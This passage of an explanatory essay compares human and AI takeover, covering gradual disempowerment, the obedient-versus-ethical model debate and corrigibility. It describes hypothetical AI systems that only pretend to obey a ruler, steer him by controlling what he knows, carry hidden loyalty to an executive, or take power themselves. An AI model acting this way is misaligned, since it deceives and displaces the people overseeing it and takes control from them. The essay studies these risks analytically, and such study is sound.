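| Need for other people | Soldiers, officials and workers | Very little | None once robots can maintain it |
| What might change the ruler's mind | Argument, affection, experience | The same, unless he alters his own brain | Retraining, if anyone still has access |

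The 2% figure applies to the first column. A human ruler in the second column might be as unlikely as the machine to be removed in any given year, and then only his character would distinguish him from it.

One participant had discussed a more hopeful version of AI rule with Claude Sonnet 3.6, in which an AI guardian would govern for a fixed term and people could then choose a different model or end the arrangement. Another liked the idea of appointing a model that never changes, because power couldn't corrupt it. However, nobody could argue an unchanging ruler out of a mistake either, so people would need to be able to replace it when its term ended. Claude said it would work to hand power back, but this is untested because no model has yet held that kind of power.

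None of these comparisons applies to extinction, because it would leave nobody to make things better. People living under a bad ruler, human or artificial, have some chance of a better one, however small.

### When a ruler depends on machines

The two kinds of takeover are also hard to separate. As one forum commenter pointed out, anyone who took over the world would observe, decide and act largely through AI, and any AI that took over would be a product of human design and training. The commenter also asked what would happen to a ruler who joined his brain to a machine, and whether the result would be good, bad or just strange.

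Even a ruler who kept an ordinary brain might not stay in charge. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A world ruler might similarly keep approving decisions that his AI systems had made.

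One way to tell who rules is to imagine that the apparent ruler changes his mind about an important policy and orders the machines to reverse it. If they would do it, a human rules. If they would only pretend to obey, or would always talk him out of it, the machines rule. Many possible cases fall between these two, where the machines obey every order but he knows only what they tell him and chooses only among plans they have written. The same test can also show that a human is behind an apparent AI takeover, if an executive has trained the system to be secretly loyal to him.

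If human rule can turn into AI rule, it matters less which kind of takeover happens. Let H be the value of a future under lasting human rule, A the value of one under AI rule, and q the chance that a human takeover ends in AI control. The expected value of a human takeover is then (1 − q) × H + q × A, which differs from A by (1 − q) × (H − A). If q is 40%, the gap between the two kinds of takeover is 60% of what it would be if human rule were certain to last, whichever is better.

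### Obedient machines or ethical ones

Developers implicitly take a position on this comparison when they decide how a model should behave. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) describe a growing debate over whether AI systems should be obedient or ethical. An obedient system is less likely to seize power itself but more likely to help its owner do so, while an ethical one might refuse to help with a coup but also act on its own judgement in other matters. In a forum version, *AI character is a big deal*, they list refusal to help with coups among the factors that will affect how concentrated power becomes. They don't claim that either character is the right one.

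Someone who fears a human dictator more than an AI takeover should therefore want models that refuse some orders, while someone who fears an AI takeover more should want corrigible models, which accept correction and shutdown. A developer might try to get both by training a corrigible model to refuse to take part in a seizure of power. Refusing an order is compatible with corrigibility as long as the model doesn't resist being retrained. But a would-be dictator who controlled the developer could then retrain the model to help him.

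Greenblatt sees the same dilemma. He told Patel he would prefer models to represent their users faithfully, within certain limits, as a lawyer represents a client. But he also worries that a government staffed by such models would have nobody to obstruct or expose it when it did something villainous but legal. Giving the models a conscience might not help much, because he expects the most powerful governments to override any safeguard that got in their way. The safeguards would then restrain only ordinary users, who lack the power to take over.
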